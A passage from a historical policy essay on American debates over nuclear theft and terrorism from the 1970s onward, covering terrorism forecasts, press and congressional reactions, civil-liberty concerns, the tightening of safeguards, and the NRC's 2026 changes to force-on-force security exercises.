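Some of Jenkins's contemporaries drew a more alarming conclusion from the same uncertainty. Bruce Blair, a former air force officer, and Garry Brewer, a political scientist, were both at Yale when they published *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (1977). They agreed that nuclear terrorism was unlikely in the near future, but argued that governments could not refine their defenses against it by trial and error, as they can with most policies, because a single failure would be a catastrophe.

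Blair and Brewer also thought the government was worrying about too narrow a danger. Since the Apollo shortage, officials and researchers had concentrated on terrorists who might steal material from civilian plants and make a bomb. Blair and Brewer feared that terrorists might instead steal a finished weapon from the military or seize control of one, and they found almost no public research on the subject. The AEC's outside panel had raised the theft of weapons in 1967, but Blair and Brewer believed people had forgotten it. Their concern rested partly on weaknesses they had found in the security of American missiles. The authorities told them the weaknesses had been dealt with but would not say how, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger remained.

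Blair and Brewer's view of terrorists' motives was closer to Jenkins's than their tone suggests. They thought that most terrorists would gain more by threatening to use a nuclear weapon than by exploding it, since an explosion might destroy things they hoped to control. They made an exception for terrorists secretly fighting a war for a government, which might benefit from an explosion and could supply the resources. They had no direct evidence that any group wanted a bomb, but they wrote that one "could assume" that some fraction of terrorists, however small, would seek one, and that this was enough to justify better security at poorly protected sites.

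Blair and Brewer mainly compared nuclear terrorism with nuclear war, which was also unlikely. The United States spent a substantial share of its national income on preventing nuclear war, but nobody had made a comprehensive effort to prevent nuclear terrorism. Equal odds would not justify equal spending, because a nuclear war would kill far more people than one crude bomb. The comparison works better as an argument about responsibility. Blair and Brewer wanted one capable body to oversee all nuclear activities that terrorists might exploit, since better security at one site might send them to another. Jenkins had also noticed that no single agency had both the responsibility and the power to deal with terrorism.

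Blair and Brewer gave a good reason not to be reassured by the record. They wrote that terrorism rose and fell less because of government action than because of the terrorists' own self-restraint. If so, a quiet period did not prove that the defences worked, and it could end whenever the terrorists changed their minds.

### From past groups to future ones

Jenkins based his case on how terrorists had behaved over a fairly short period, and one of his main pieces of evidence soon became weaker. In June 1977, OTA told Congress that no terrorist incident in the past 50 years had killed more than 150 people, and that incidents with more than 20 deaths were rare. The next year, an arson attack on a theatre in Iran killed over 400. Jenkins noted that the details were unclear and that nobody had claimed responsibility. He took this silence as a sign that terrorists were still reluctant to take credit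 for mass murder, but any such reluctance had not prevented the attack.

RAND had written a report for OTA that spring, and its seven conclusions were the same ones Jenkins gave in his speech. Whole passages of the speech and of OTA's chapter are almost identical, so the chapter is not independent support for Jenkins. Congress's own advisers were giving it much the same analysis that Jenkins had given the Arms Control Association.

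A deeper problem was that Jenkins had good evidence about the typical terrorist group, but the danger came from a rare one, and the record covered too few groups to rule that out. OTA counted more than 140 organisations that had taken part in international terrorism since 1968, though some were fictitious names that groups used to disguise their own part in an attack. None was known to have sought a nuclear weapon. But if one group in every 100 would try to get one, there would still be about a 24 percent chance of finding no such group among 140, so the record could not exclude that rate. If another 140 groups then appeared, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one of them would try.

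Jenkins himself emphasised that future groups might also differ from the old ones. He found it hard to imagine whom the AEC's panel had in mind when it warned of terrorists in 1967, because the well-organised international groups of the 1970s had hardly existed then. If a new kind of terrorist had emerged in the ten years since, another might emerge in the next ten. His candidates included a mad scientist working for an extremist group and fanatical opponents of nuclear power, though he admitted that they sounded like characters in novels.

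He also warned that a first success would make further attempts more likely, because other groups would copy it. This is a problem for any forecast based on past cases, since the groups on record had all made their choices before anyone had succeeded.

Jenkins's line about people watching nevertheless became the accepted view. Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update* that Bruce Hoffman, who had worked with Jenkins at RAND, challenged it almost 20 years later.

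## How the press, Congress, industry and critics received the warnings

By November 1974, Higinbotham wrote, safeguards had replaced reactor safety as the nuclear issue in the public eye. He credited this partly to Willrich and Taylor's book and partly to John McPhee's profile of Taylor. Taylor hoped to make nuclear power secure, but his most active readers hoped to stop plutonium fuel altogether. The companies that would have to pay for better security doubted they needed it.

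### McPhee and the news coverage

Journalists had written about nuclear theft before. Speth and colleagues cite Deborah Shapley's April 1971 article in *Science* on the danger of a plutonium black market. In January 1973 the *Washington Monthly* ran Timothy Ingram's "Nuclear Hijacking: Now Within the Grasp of Any Bright Lunatic". The AEC had also been presenting information much like Taylor's for years, though Higinbotham described its contributions as "cool technical papers" for professional meetings.

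McPhee's *The Curve of Binding Energy* appeared as a series of articles in the *New Yorker* in December 1973 and as a book in 1974. McPhee visited nuclear installations with Taylor and used Taylor's life to explain how the industry worked, how someone might steal from it and what the AEC and the companies were doing to prevent this. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer thought the nonchalance of people in the field had spurred McPhee on. The reviewer also noted that Taylor, who had designed the largest fission bomb ever exploded, now had "a total conviction" that nobody should use nuclear weapons under any circumstances.

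Higinbotham thought McPhee's book was a "magic combination" that appealed to lay readers and taught them painlessly. It was less valuable as evidence. McPhee reported that some people doubted whether a small group could make a bomb, but he had Taylor answer them, so readers who were convinced were relying on the opinion of one brilliant designer.

The warnings soon reached Europe, in a more frightening form. McPhee's French publisher called the book *La bombe chez vous* (1975), "the bomb in your home", and put "the nightmares of Professor Taylor" in the subtitle. In West Germany the magazine *Der Spiegel* quoted Willrich and Taylor to support its case against nuclear power. When a German colleague asked Higinbotham about this, he replied that the magazine must have taken the quotations out of context, since both authors favoured nuclear power. He does not seem to have checked. The quotations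 could have been fair, because a reader can accept their account of the danger and still reject their confidence in the remedy.

After the NOVA film of March 1975, newspapers found an easy story in student bomb designs, but some reporters did more useful work. In February 1976 Barbara Newman of National Public Radio revealed that workers who handled bomb-grade uranium at the plant in Erwin, Tennessee, were on an "honor system" and that nobody searched them when they left. The *Washington Star* took up the story. The same month *U.S. News & World Report* quoted Charles Brennan, a former assistant director of the FBI who had advised the NRC, as saying "The safeguards are a joke." Tamplin and Cochran presented both reports to Congress.

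Newman's report was much better evidence than a student's drawing because it described a particular fault at a named plant, and the authorities could check it. The NRC's inspections that spring supported her account, finding that poor searches of people leaving were one of the most common faults. Brennan's remark was more memorable but didn't identify which safeguards had failed, or where.

Press coverage is only a rough guide to how worried the public was, since editors like a frightening story whether or not it worries their readers. Politicians' actions are another sign, and they suggest real but limited concern.

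### Ribicoff and Congress

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, released the Rosenbaum report to the public. According to Speth and colleagues, the text was in the *Congressional Record* by 30 April 1974, the day after the report's date. Critics could now quote the AEC's own consultants against it. Cochran and Tamplin (1977) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the report "shook up some people in the AEC". The agency had its staff review the findings, and the staff agreed with them.

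Ribicoff's timing was good, because Congress was already working on a bill to break up the AEC. Eight weeks later he submitted the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The act that Congress passed that autumn required the new NRC to spend a year studying safeguards. Tamplin and Cochran obtained a draft summary of this study, in which the NRC's staff wrote that Rosenbaum and his colleagues had heightened Congress's concern. This is good evidence that Rosenbaum's report influenced the demand for a study, but not that fear of theft caused the break-up of the AEC. People had wanted the break-up for other reasons, above all the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

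Some senators also felt that they knew too little to judge such questions. In July 1974 Stuart Symington of Missouri introduced a bill to ensure that the Senate received the nuclear information it needed to make decisions. The Office of Management and Budget told President Gerald Ford in *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) that the version Congress passed required the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to report to both houses every year. Willrich and Taylor had complained of Congress's ignorance about nuclear theft, and Symington evidently thought that this ignorance extended beyond theft.

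The House held a broad inquiry the following spring, recorded in the Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975). Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the subcommittee, opened by saying he shared the critics' worry that terrorists or governments might divert nuclear material to make weapons. But he saw a strong case for nuclear power, and he thought the right policy might lie between stopping it and carrying on as before. His witnesses included Taylor, Willrich, Speth, Cochran, the NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky, and the president of the company building the reprocessing plant in South Carolina.

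Even at the height of the alarm, Congress treated theft as one of several nuclear problems. Udall set aside one morning of the four days of hearings for the plutonium economy and theft, and that session takes up about 60 of the record's 900 pages. Those pages include an item on a bomb design by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably the one in the NOVA film from eight weeks earlier. Most of the rest of the record covers reactor accidents, radioactive waste, exports, the breeder and the demand for electricity.

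Ribicoff stayed interested and joined Senators John Glenn and Charles Percy in asking for the study that OTA completed in 1977. Glenn presented it to President Carter at the White House, and NZPA-Reuter reported the news in New Zealand.

### Theft as a case against plutonium fuel

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) used much of Willrich and Taylor's evidence to reach a conclusion the two men rejected. In September 1974 Speth and colleagues argued that the country should not use plutonium as a commercial fuel, at least for the time being. They cited the risk of theft, plutonium's toxicity and the threat to civil liberties. Theft linked these arguments, because it was the reason a plutonium industry would need so much policing.

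The NRDC argued that safeguards would have to be "essentially infallible", and that human institutions never were. One shipment of nuclear material bound for Missouri had ended up in Boston, and another, between two cities in California, had ended up in Tijuana, Mexico. The New York police had lost heroin they had confiscated. The NRDC also cited a supporter of the industry, Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He had written in 1972 that nuclear scientists had made "a Faustian bargain with society", offering inexhaustible energy in return for unusual vigilance and unusually long-lived institutions. In an unpublished 1973 paper, he suggested the Catholic Church as the best model for such an institution.

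The demand for infallibility was too strong. Society tolerates some risk from dams and chemical works, and Willrich and Taylor had admitted that no safeguards could be perfect. The NRDC was on firmer ground when it asked what the country would get in return for the risk. Speth and colleagues estimated that recycling plutonium would cut the cost of the nuclear fuel cycle by 10 to 15 percent. The fuel cycle made up less than 20 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and nuclear plants would supply about 15 percent of the country's energy in 1985. At most, the saving would be:

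**15% × 20% × 15% = 0.45% of the country's energy costs**

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that a share of the energy supply is the same share of the cost. The choice of total also makes the saving look as small as possible. A company with a nuclear plant would compare the saving with the cost of its own electricity and expect to save up to 3 percent. That is enough to interest a company, but it is a modest gain to weigh against even a small chance of losing part of a city.

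The NRDC offered three alternatives to the AEC's plan. The country could close its reactors, keep them but ban plutonium fuel, or put off the decision for several years until it knew more about safeguards and toxicity. Speth and colleagues thought the last option should win general support. It was the easiest to defend. People could support a delay without believing that theft was likely, and it would cost little because industry had not yet invested heavily in plutonium fuel.

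In early 1976 the NRDC also petitioned the NRC for emergency measures to protect nuclear material already in private hands. The group had obtained a memorandum in which Carl Builder, head of the NRC's safeguards division, worried that some or even many licensed plants might be unable to stop one dishonest employee or three armed outsiders. Its suggestions included having federal marshals guard the material and stopping every shipment that national defence did not require. According to Cochran and Tamplin, the NRC's staff refused in March, calling the action "unnecessary" and complaining that the petition ignored the licensees' competing interests.

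Two months later, the joint NRC-ERDA review found that every licensed plant it visited had needed improvements. The petitioners had been right about the state of the plants, and the staff had turned them down before knowing the results of its own agency's inspections. It is less clear whether this was an emergency, because nobody had evidence that an attack was coming.

By March 1977 Cochran and Tamplin were giving governments priority over terrorists. India had tested its device, about a dozen other countries without nuclear weapons planned to build reprocessing plants, and they now called the spread of reprocessing the fundamental problem. They described theft as an equally serious threat but left it to the second half of their paper. They also overstated their evidence, calling it "abundantly clear" that someone could steal material from a licensed plant and make it into a bomb "without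 great difficulty". The inspections supported their claim about theft, but their claim about making a bomb went well beyond what OTA would say a month later.

### The industry's doubts

Companies that held nuclear material mostly objected that nobody had shown a need for much stricter security. Speth and colleagues quote three companies' responses to tighter rules the AEC proposed in 1973. Kerr-McGee, which processed nuclear fuel in Oklahoma, said it knew of no industrial sabotage that would justify such strict requirements. Westinghouse said the rules would be a step backwards to the security practices of the wartime bomb project. United Nuclear disliked the reliance on armed guards and thought the best protection was to detect a theft promptly and report it.

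Kerr-McGee's objection was reasonable, because a regulator should be able to justify the costs it imposes, and the AEC had not explained what kind of attack it had in mind. But the good record came from a small industry. Speth and colleagues expected commercial reactors to yield some 140 tons of recoverable plutonium by 1985, and a few quiet years with much smaller amounts were weak evidence of whether anyone would try to steal from an industry of that size. The record was also less reliable than it looked, since the plants' accounts could not rule out unnoticed thefts.

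United Nuclear preferred detection, which works only if someone responds to the alarm, and the GAO's auditors had found that a response could not be relied on. Still, the company was right to worry about gun battles. In *Policing Plutonium*, Russell Ayres pointed out that even a failed attack could be a catastrophe if either side damaged the plant and released radioactive material.

The NRC's own staff also doubted the warnings. At a meeting with the NRDC on 13 February 1976, they said that the guards required by the rules could defeat two attackers and hold off as many as ten until help arrived. The staff assumed that attackers would carry only small weapons and asked whether the NRDC had evidence to the contrary. Cochran replied that Patty Hearst, the kidnapped newspaper heiress who had joined her captors in a bank robbery, had certainly been better armed than that. The example supported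 his point, because her captors were a small group of American amateurs who had needed no help from abroad to get their guns. A year later, Cochran and Tamplin noted that officials now conceded that attackers might have machine guns and explosives.

Many people in the field also resented the tone of the debate. *Cornerback Security* (Wolf, 1981) describes a San Francisco meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, the professional body for safeguards specialists. Participants generally agreed that campaigners had made the industry a victim of "emotional tactics", especially by linking nuclear power with atomic war. The complaint had some merit for ordinary power-station fuel, but separated plutonium can be used to make a bomb. Taylor, who had done the most to publicise that link, wanted the industry to succeed.

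Michael Von Grey, who oversaw security at the Department of Energy's weapons plants, told Wolf that the plants' defence was "unbeaten, untied and unscored upon". L.D.Y. Ong, an NRC analyst who sympathised with the industry, suggested that this record might only mean that nobody had made a serious attempt.

Jenkins gave the industry a better argument than any of these, because he offered a reason why terrorists might not want a bomb. But his line about terrorists wanting a lot of people watching was short enough for either side to quote without his reasoning. Diamond (1981) reports in *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* that Gilinsky quoted it to an industry conference in September 1975. Diamond, an energy reporter critical of the industry, quotes the same line to argue that nuclear blackmail is a "nearly ideal weapon", although Jenkins had decided by 1977 that it would usually be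 a poor choice for terrorists.

### What guarding plutonium might cost in freedom

Ayres's 1975 article gave the fullest version of the argument that protecting plutonium would itself do harm. He accepted that existing safeguards were inadequate and that a theft could lead to a disaster. For that reason, he argued, almost any measure that made a theft slightly less likely would seem justified once plutonium was in commercial use, and judges afraid of a catastrophic mistake would not block it. He concluded that the country had to weigh the loss of liberty before it allowed plutonium fuel, because afterwards it would be too late.

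The loss would begin with the industry's workers. In August 1974 Congress authorised the AEC to require investigations of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to special nuclear material. Ayres feared that employers would treat belonging to a dissident group, or criticising the industry, as a sign of untrustworthiness. He cited Kerr-McGee, which had seen no need for stricter security in 1973 but had since made workers at its plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, take lie-detector tests. The tests included questions that seem unlikely to have identified a thief, such as whether workers belonged to the union, had talked to newspaper reporters or had ever had an affair with a colleague.

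Other objections to vetting were more practical. Coleman, in *International Safeguards Against Non-Government Nuclear Theft*, expected managers to complain about the expense, unions to defend their existing agreements, and local governments to worry about equal opportunity. A Westinghouse manager had already raised the issue of equal opportunity, because some companies had committed to hiring the long-term unemployed, who were the most likely to fail a background check.

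Outside the plants, Ayres expected informers and wiretaps. Rosenbaum and his colleagues had called for intelligence agencies to infiltrate groups that might want nuclear material, which Ayres found "rather startling". The AEC did not mention covert surveillance in its draft environmental statement. Ayres doubted that judges would restrain the police, since they had refused none of the 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. The risk to lawful protest was real. Speth and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of August 1974 that the Texas state police were keeping files on opponents of nuclear power. The police said they had information that some of these people might sabotage power lines, but would not reveal what it was.

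Ayres thought the worst measures would follow an actual theft. Radiation detectors would do little to help find the plutonium, so the police would have to search people's homes. The Supreme Court had already allowed housing inspectors to search whole areas without suspecting any particular household, and Ayres expected judges to allow the same in searches for plutonium. If the thieves threatened to use a bomb, the government might impose curfews, put the army in charge and let military courts try civilians. He feared brutal interrogations if the government had only hours to act.

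Some of these burdens were more certain than others. Vetting would affect thousands of workers every year, even if no one ever attempted a theft. The searches and military courts would come only after a theft, so anyone who thought a theft very unlikely could largely discount them, though such a person would also have less reason to want the vetting. A ban on plutonium fuel would not have removed the danger completely, because a theft of highly enriched uranium would lead to the same searches.

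Defenders of strict safeguards did not deny that the measures would intrude on people's lives. Willrich and Taylor wrote that the danger might justify the intrusion. The AEC thought that a federal guard force would be larger, better armed and more consistent than private guards. It also argued that security was much simpler when the people handling plutonium were known to be trustworthy, and that recent court rulings had made this hard to establish. Ayres answered that a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent, and that an honest employee could turn dishonest later. His objection shows that vetting would miss some thieves, but not that it would be useless.

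A more promising reply was that some protective measures would cost money but not restrict freedom. The industry could put its plants on shared sites to reduce transport, or mix plutonium with strongly radioactive material to make it dangerous to handle. Ayres himself wanted the AEC to consider both. But Speth and colleagues pointed out that the second measure could add substantially to the cost of plutonium fuel, which was supposed to save money. They also noted that the industry's plans were already well advanced and did not include shared sites.

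Some of what Ayres feared came about without a plutonium economy. Diamond reports that in 1975 a Virginia electricity company asked the state for broad powers of arrest and access to citizens' criminal records. It got the power to make arrests on its own property and a promise that the authorities would help it with inquiries about local agitators. In Britain, the atomic energy authority's special police grew from 400 to 600 officers between 1976 and 1979. Diamond describes it as the only British police force with both automatic weapons and a chief who did not answer to an elected body. These measures fell far short of martial law, but no one had stolen enough plutonium for a bomb.

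### Whether to talk about it in public

Anyone who warned the public about nuclear theft was also informing potential thieves. Taylor had raised the matter inside the government for years before McPhee wrote about him. He and Willrich had also argued that experts could not decide for the public how much risk to accept, and people can't consent to a risk they have never heard of. Much of the science was already in libraries, though Taylor did withhold some information.

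These are good reasons for telling people that the danger existed, but weaker reasons for discussing how a small group might build a bomb, which, as Higinbotham noted, Taylor also did in McPhee's book. Voters could judge whether the government should spend more on guards without knowing those details. Taylor probably had to give some detail to persuade the sceptics, who would otherwise have dismissed the threat as fantasy, but every other reader could see it too.

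Officials faced the same problem with security at the plants. After the February 1976 meeting, the NRC's staff asked the NRDC not to release the transcript, because it revealed how the staff decided whether a plant's safeguards were adequate. The commissioners decided to publish it before the NRDC replied. The staff's concern was legitimate, since an attacker would like to know what the guards expected. But the transcript also showed how modest those expectations were, and outsiders could hardly have challenged them without it.

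Publicity makes the public safer if the security improvements it prompts outweigh any extra attempts it inspires. In a hypothetical case, if publicity led to 50 percent more attempts but also to better security that cut each attempt's chance of success by 40 percent, the overall risk would fall by 10 percent (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If better security cut the chance of success by only 20 percent, the overall risk would rise by 20 percent. Timing also matters, because a magazine can spread an idea in a week, while the AEC took more than a year to propose new rules.

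At least one person had the idea independently of McPhee. In October 1970 somebody wrote to the city of Orlando, Florida, threatening to destroy it with a hydrogen bomb unless he received $1 million and safe passage out of the country. Coleman recounts that the police showed the enclosed diagram to an Air Force armament officer, who thought the device would probably work. The AEC could tell the city only that no shipments were missing and that it knew of no obvious losses. Officials had already collected the money when they discovered that the writer was a 14-year-old science honours student.

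## How the safeguards were tightened, and later loosened

In 1965 an American company could hold highly enriched uranium without any federal rule on how to guard it. By 1980 it needed armed guards, alarms, searches at the gate and a plan for defeating a specified kind of attacking force. Bunn explains such changes by a pattern he calls "punctuated equilibrium". For long periods, officials and companies believe that nuclear terrorism is not a serious threat and that existing security is good enough. Then a shock, usually a major incident, helps reformers win better rules before complacency returns. The pattern fits the 1970s fairly well, although the government was often already working on new rules when the shock came. It fits the loosening of 2026 less well, because that was a deliberate policy rather than a gradual slide.

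### From no rules to weak ones

Wolf recounts that after the Second World War, nuclear security mainly meant keeping weapon secrets from the Soviet bloc, and theft by terrorists was not a pressing concern. The first regulations that the AEC's staff wrote for private industry, in the mid-1950s, included rules on "the distribution and safeguarding of fissionable materials", according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). But they left guards, fences and locks to the companies.

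Bunn cites official photographs of containers of highly enriched uranium sitting unguarded on an airport trolley. The reprocessing plant at West Valley had a large stock of separated plutonium, with one guard during the day and none at night.

After large amounts of uranium were found missing at Apollo, and later at Erwin, in 1965, the AEC first tried to improve its measurements. It tightened its accounting rules and made Los Alamos the lead laboratory for instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. This was a natural response to a discrepancy in the records, but it could not stop someone from stealing the material. The AEC's first physical protection rules for licensees took effect only in July 1970, five years after the Apollo shortage and more than three after the outside panel had asked for minimum standards.

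Bunn calls these rules "quite weak". They required little more than a locked building with either an alarm or a patrol every four hours, and did not specify what these measures had to achieve, so a plant could comply and still be easy to rob.

### Munich and the rules of 1973

On 5 September 1972, eight Palestinian gunmen entered the Olympic village in Munich and took members of the Israeli team hostage, and eleven Israelis died. According to Bunn, the attack made people see a large, well-trained team of attackers in the middle of a modern country as a real danger. A watchman making rounds every four hours could not have stopped such a team.

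The AEC proposed stronger rules in February 1973 and issued them that November. Licensees with significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium now had to have armed guards, more than one layer of barriers, alarms and searches, and submit written security plans. Shipments by road needed armed escorts or specially protected vehicles. The AEC also made Sandia the lead laboratory for physical protection. Sandia's engineers traced each path an attacker might take to a nuclear weapon, looked for ways to block it, and found many serious gaps. A veteran of this work told Bunn that the only reason no U.S. nuclear weapon had been stolen before 1973 was that nobody had tried.

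Munich probably sped up these rules more than it caused them. The AEC was already drafting stricter ones before the attack, and the congressional audit that Bunn lists among its consequences had begun that summer. But the AEC had been slow to act, and after Munich it was much harder to argue that the threat was imaginary.

Kerr-McGee, Westinghouse and United Nuclear still objected, telling the AEC that it was asking for too much or for the wrong things. Bunn reports that when the AEC first required at least a couple of armed guards on shipments, the industry called this unnecessary and probably ineffective. These complaints are odd together, because if two guards are too few to stop an attack, the obvious remedy is more guards.

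The rules still did not specify how strong an attack a plant had to withstand.

### A new regulator with a duty to act

The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 took civilian nuclear regulation away from the agency that promoted nuclear power. It gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a separate office for nuclear materials, explicitly responsible for protecting them against threats, theft and sabotage. Bunn takes these provisions as a clear sign that Congress expected the NRC to deal with security immediately. *Nuclear Security and Safeguards*, a page on the NRC's website, still cites the act as one of the legal foundations for the agency's work on safeguards.

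Congress also told the NRC to study whether the government should guard private plants. The NRC reported in 1976 that private guards could do as well as government ones if they were properly trained and qualified, so companies kept control of their own security. Congress had authorised the background checks that Russell Ayres had worried about, but the NRC took six years to adopt a rule on them for plants with bomb-usable material, in November 1980.

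### Naming the enemy

In the second half of the decade, the NRC began to describe the attackers a plant had to defeat, as well as the locks and alarms it needed. This description is called the design basis threat. The 1976 inspectors used an early version, with three outsiders or one dishonest employee. The NRC soon told plants to prepare for two or more employees conspiring with several outsiders who had automatic rifles and high explosives. In November 1979 it issued a new rule, based on a similar threat, for plants with bomb-usable material. The published text described the attackers as a small, well-trained group that might have inside help, but did not specify how many.

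By then the Department of Energy, which took over the government's weapons plants in 1977, had its own design basis threat. Both agencies had begun force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach a target while the plant's guards try to stop it. These exercises test whether the guards, alarms and barriers work together, not just whether the company has put up a required fence.

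Regulators still had to choose the size of the attacking force on thin evidence. Each extra attacker means more guards and higher costs, so companies have a strong reason to argue for a smaller attacking force. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the government keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers.

### Reform without a disaster

Bunn points out that governments can also produce shocks on purpose, by investigating and testing, instead of waiting for a disaster to prompt better security. In 1960 a team from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe that stored American nuclear weapons. At one base it found aircraft loaded with live American weapons and ready to take off, with foreign pilots. The only sign of American control was "a lonely 18-year-old sentry armed with a carbine". The visit led the government to fit the first locks designed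 to stop anyone from using a weapon without permission.

The civilian reforms of the 1970s owed a good deal to the 1973 audit, the Rosenbaum report and the 1976 inspections, which put pressure on regulators without a theft having to happen first. The design basis threat, for example, grew out of studies and inspections rather than an attack on a nuclear plant.

The Department of Energy repeated the exercise in 1985, when a team reviewed security at all its sites and made 94 recommendations. The department spent an estimated $1.5 billion carrying them out. Within a few years its security budgets were falling again, and its security managers warned that they could not adequately protect nuclear weapons and materials without immediate action.

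Bunn writes that companies and the operators of government sites resisted each of these improvements. They argued that the old approach was enough, that the new requirements cost too much and that people were overstating the threat. They lobbied to weaken proposed rules and often succeeded, although they usually came to support the requirements later. Bunn was most struck that their satisfaction with existing security seemed unrelated to how good it was.

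This is a good reason to give little weight to an industry's assurances that it is secure. It doesn't settle whether any particular rule was worth its cost, because a manager who underrates the threat can still be right that a particular measure wastes money. Campaigners against plutonium fuel also hardly changed their opinion. They called security inadequate both before and after the 1973 rules, though the 1976 inspections confirmed their view.

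### Having less plutonium to steal

In 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council had urged keeping plutonium out of commerce rather than guarding it. The government eventually did this, but mainly for a reason other than the risk of theft.

According to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was a minor part of President Richard Nixon's foreign policy until India's nuclear test of May 1974. The test showed that a government able to extract plutonium from used fuel could make a nuclear explosive. American companies wanted to extract plutonium commercially at home, and several other countries were planning their own plants. A government with such a plant could follow the rules for years and still be close to having a bomb.

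In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States should not go ahead with reprocessing unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. On 7 April 1977 Carter went further and indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and the use of plutonium as fuel. He refused federal money for the reprocessing plant in South Carolina and put off the commercial use of breeder reactors. That December the NRC ended its proceedings on whether to license plutonium fuel.

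Carter's statement dealt mainly with the spread of weapons to other countries, and also cited scientific and economic evidence. He could hardly ask other governments to give up reprocessing while American companies were starting it. Theft by terrorists was at most a supporting reason for his deferral of reprocessing, which did not affect highly enriched uranium. If theft had been the main reason, he would presumably have wanted to address that uranium too, since American licensees held more than thirty times as much of it as of plutonium.

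The campaign about theft still mattered, because it helped keep plutonium fuel in dispute until a president was ready to stop it. Whatever Carter's motives, his decision probably did more than any guard force to reduce the danger Willrich and Taylor had predicted, since most of the plutonium they worried about remained unseparated in used fuel.

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan lifted Carter's ban on reprocessing, but the industry did not revive. By then reprocessing looked like a poor investment, and companies could expect another president to ban it again. Britain, France and Japan continued their own programmes, so Carter's example had much less effect abroad than he had hoped.

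### A convention for material in transit

A terrorist group could also steal material in one country and use it in another. In September 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed to the United Nations an international convention with standards for protecting nuclear material in use, storage and transit.

The treaty that governments agreed to was narrower. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in 1987, required countries to protect civilian material during international transport, make nuclear theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help each other recover stolen material. It set no rules for guarding plants within a country, which governments saw as their own business, and it left out military material. The International Atomic Energy Agency could only make recommendations for protecting plants,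 although Bunn notes that many agreements to supply nuclear technology refer to these.

In 2005 the parties agreed to extend the convention to plants and to material in domestic use, but the amendment took another 11 years to come into force. In the meantime, according to Bunn, an American team visited a foreign site sometime between 2005 and 2010 that held a large amount of highly enriched uranium, and found no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or video cameras. The country agreed to install them, but some of the work was still going on when congressional auditors visited in 2010 or 2011.

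### When the tests gave bad results

In the United States, mock attacks continued after public attention had moved on to reactor safety. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes what happened to them. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning group, and has pressed the NRC for stronger security for more than twenty years.

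By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 nuclear power stations then running with mock attacks. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, the attackers got far enough that a real attack could have caused a meltdown. The owners had strengthened their security before the tests, so a surprise attack might have succeeded more often. The exercises simulated sabotage, not theft, but they are among the best evidence of how well private guards at nuclear sites could fight.

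On Bunn's account, results like these should lead to reform, but according to Lyman, the industry pushed to end the tests, and the NRC closed the programme that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal objection, and the NRC restored the programme after the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping", but the agency was on course to accept the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made weaker security politically impossible.

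This episode qualifies Bunn's point about tests. The investigations of the 1970s led to reform partly because Congress wanted the results and was willing to act on them. In 1998 the industry, which had the most to lose from bad results, also had the most influence over whether the tests continued.

After 2001 the NRC required plants to prepare for a larger attacking force, over the industry's objections about cost. In 2005 Congress wrote the tests into law, requiring the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years, and to limit any conflict of interest that could affect the results. Lyman puts the failure rate since then at 5 to 10 percent a year. Better security probably explains much of the fall from 47 percent, but he accuses the NRC of gradually weakening the programme, so the figures may not be fully comparable.

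### Letting operators run their own mock attacks

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its rules wholesale and to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The NRC staff's response, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026), proposed cutting the hours spent on routine security inspections by about half. But it recommended that the NRC itself run two mock attacks at each power station every three years, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

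The five commissioners decided otherwise in early April. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will run one exercise at each station and watch another that the operator runs during the three-year cycle that began in January 2026. After that, it will only watch a single exercise run by the operator. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) contrasts this decision with the staff's recommendation, and Lyman adds that the staff had not even offered the commissioners' choice as an option. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028, before the cycle ends that December.

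Fewer exercises make weaknesses harder to find. If a plant has a weakness that attackers would exploit one time in four, two independent exercises have a 44 percent chance of exposing it, and one has a 25 percent chance.

Who organises the exercise also matters. Until now the NRC has supplied the mock attackers and their equipment. A company that stages its own exercise has good reason to want its guards to win, and it can make that more likely without cheating by choosing a scenario they have practised.

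In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC defends the changes by arguing that 25 years of experience allow it to meet the same goals with about half the resources. Its inspectors will focus on how well a plant's security performs and spend less time on separate requirements. That aim is sensible, and it was also the idea behind the design basis threat. The commissioners told the staff to change course promptly if performance declines. But mock attacks are one of the main ways to detect a decline, so making them less independent also weakens this safeguard.

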